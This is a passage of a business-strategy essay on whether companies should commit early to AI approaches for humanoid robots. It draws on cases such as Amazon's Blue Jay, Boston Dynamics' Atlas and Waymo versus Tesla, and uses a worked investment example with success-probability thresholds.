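Winning customers early is less of an advantage than it seems. GXO has extended its work with Agility after two years of using Digit, but it has also run pilots with five humanoid suppliers and plans to take up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik. Evidently, a customer might still consider a better robot from a late entrant.

The theory still supports some hurry. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* treats the expected arrival of competitors as raising the cost of waiting. Pindyck gives the extreme case of a market large enough for only one firm, where a firm that waits may lose everything. The humanoid market is nothing like that yet. The Star's *America wants to make its own humanoid robots. That won't be easy* (2026) reports that new American start-ups are betting they can still compete, even though China already makes humanoids by the thousand.

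Practical skill may last longer than data or customers. A company that has run robots in a warehouse knows how to connect them to the customer's software, which parts wear out and what a safety assessor will ask. Most of this knowledge stays useful when the company changes its model, and a competitor cannot download it.

### How an early start loses its value

A company that commits early may build around the wrong method. Trained networks replaced the equations that kept Atlas upright, and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which date only from 2023, already compete with models that predict video. A company that switches to a new network design can often reuse its recordings, but it has to pay for much of the training again.

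Open models reduce the penalty for committing late because they give newcomers some of what the early maker paid for. Suppose an open model has cut the late entrant's cost from 100 to 60 by the time the trial in the example ends. The trial is then worth 180p − 10, and committing now is better only if p, the chance of success, exceeds 75%.

Hardware is harder to replace than software. If the next generation of models needs touch, a fleet without touch sensors will have recorded no touch data, and its robots will need new hands. Digit's grippers suit totes, but they cannot produce training data on finger movements. Agility bears much of this risk because it owns the robots it rents out. A maker can reduce the risk by making the hands replaceable at the wrist and by recording the raw output of every sensor, including those its current model ignores.

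A lead in sales can also shrink quickly. AgiBot's share of humanoid shipments fell from 43% in the first half of 2026 to 28.8% in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Applied to Counterpoint's totals, those shares suggest that AgiBot shipped around 4,700 robots a quarter in both periods. It still led the market, but its share fell because the market's growth went to competitors. Much of that growth was in theme parks and shops, so it is weaker evidence of who leads in industrial work.

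### Blue Jay and Atlas

Blue Jay shows how quickly a promising robot can lose its place. Amazon unveiled it in October 2025 as a single workspace that replaced three robotic stations. Greenawalt reported that it could handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores at a test site in South Carolina, and that it would become a core technology for same-day delivery.

By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay, its warehouse packing robot. According to Heise's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service*, people familiar with the project told Business Insider that Amazon dropped the system because it was too complex to manufacture, had problems in operation and cost too much. *Amazon pulls the plug on 'Blue Jay' warehouse robot* (2026) adds that Amazon turned to Orbital, a modular system intended for smaller warehouses.

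These reasons don't mention the AI failing to recognise or grasp things, although the problems in operation could include such failures. Better software alone might not have saved Blue Jay. Amazon also described Blue Jay as a prototype, and limited its losses by stopping early and keeping the underlying technology for other projects.

A company can commit more boldly if it would keep something useful after a failure. If a failed commitment in the example left behind technology worth 30, the threshold would fall from 56% to 46%. A company could reuse package-recognition software on another machine, but probably not a frame built for one arrangement of arms. It can therefore commit earlier to the parts it could reuse.

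Boston Dynamics postponed preparations for a stock-market listing in September 2026 because of financial and technical difficulties, according to Infox.ru's *Boston Dynamics отложила IPO из-за убытков и проблем с Atlas* (2026). Atlas was not yet ready for mass use in factories, and analysts thought the listing might not happen until 2030.

Three weeks later the company named a new chief executive, Rohit Prasad, who had been head scientist for AI and Alexa at Amazon. The appointment suggests that the company is putting more weight on AI. Pearl (2026) reports in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that it still expects to move to large-scale manufacturing. The company has probably been able to survive its delay because Hyundai is both its owner and its first large customer. An independent start-up that told investors its robot was not ready might not get several more years.

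### What self-driving cars suggest

Waymo and Tesla have taken different routes to driverless taxis. Waymo began with driverless service in limited areas and has been adding more. Goldberg notes that people help its cars remotely in unfamiliar situations, and he has heard that Waymo combines learned models with traditional engineering. Tesla sold driver assistance to ordinary car owners and has tried to develop it into full self-driving. Waymo calls that kind of progression a "false summit", according to Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026).

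By late 2026 Waymo was well ahead nationally. It ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco alone, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares how far Waymo's and Tesla's cars drove without a human supervisor on board.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
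|---|---|---|
| Miles per week, all areas | 3.9 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week) |
| Miles per week, Austin | 406,000 (average, April to June) | 438,000 (week to 18 October) |

Waymo had driven 271 million such miles since 2020, almost a fifth of them between April and June 2026. This is good evidence that starting narrowly does not confine a company to its first market. But Waymo's long head start did not keep Tesla out of Austin, where Tesla's mileage had risen 30% in a week and may have caught up with Waymo's. Mileage also does not measure safety or profitability.

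The comparison with self-driving cars fits humanoids only loosely. Experience driving in Phoenix is useful in Dallas because both cities have roads, signs and other drivers, but experience moving totes is of little use for folding shirts. Cars are also meant to avoid touching things, so self-driving companies did not have to solve the problems of grip and force that hold back robot hands.

Tesla could sell its cars for years before the self-driving software was finished because customers could drive them themselves, and those owners paid for a fleet that collected data. Few people would buy a humanoid for their kitchen if it couldn't yet do the chores. Waymo's system already relies heavily on learning, so its success is better evidence for combining proven control with foundation models, and limiting where the system operates, than for relying on proven control alone.

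### How the answer differs between companies

A start-up with little money should be more cautious than the averages alone would justify. In the example, at a 60% chance of success, committing is worth 80 on average and the trial is worth 74, but committing carries a 40% chance of losing the whole 100. A start-up with only 100 in the bank would not survive that loss, while a failed trial would leave it with 90. Instead of committing, it can adapt an open model and spend its own money on something others lack, such as a better robot hand or access to an unusual workplace.

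Committing early can be reasonable for start-ups that raised hundreds of millions to build general models, even if they are fairly unlikely to succeed. Their investors can spread the risk over many companies. Being late would hurt these start-ups badly, and if they switched to moving totes, they would have to compete with firms that have years more experience.

A car maker with its own factories can usually wait. No competitor can take over the jobs on its assembly lines, and if someone else develops a better robot, it can buy that one. With a penalty of 20, it should commit only if the chance of success exceeds 75%. Trials are also cheap for it because it already has the stations, parts and engineers. In the meantime, it can invest in things any supplier's robot could use, such as standard parts bins and good wireless coverage. A company like Hyundai or Tesla that also wants to sell humanoids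 has more reason to hurry.

A robot maker with paying customers can try a new model on real tasks while its installed robots continue to earn money. Telexistence has more than 300 robots in Japanese convenience stores, and AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* describes the company's experiment with DreamZero, a model that predicts video. The approach is sensible, though AWS has an interest in promoting the work because it supplies the computing.

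Such a maker risks repeatedly postponing the larger decision because its current customers always need something fixed. It could decide in advance what would make it commit. One suitable condition is that a single model learns two very different jobs within a few weeks each, reaches the success rate customers require on both, and does not get worse at the first while learning the second.
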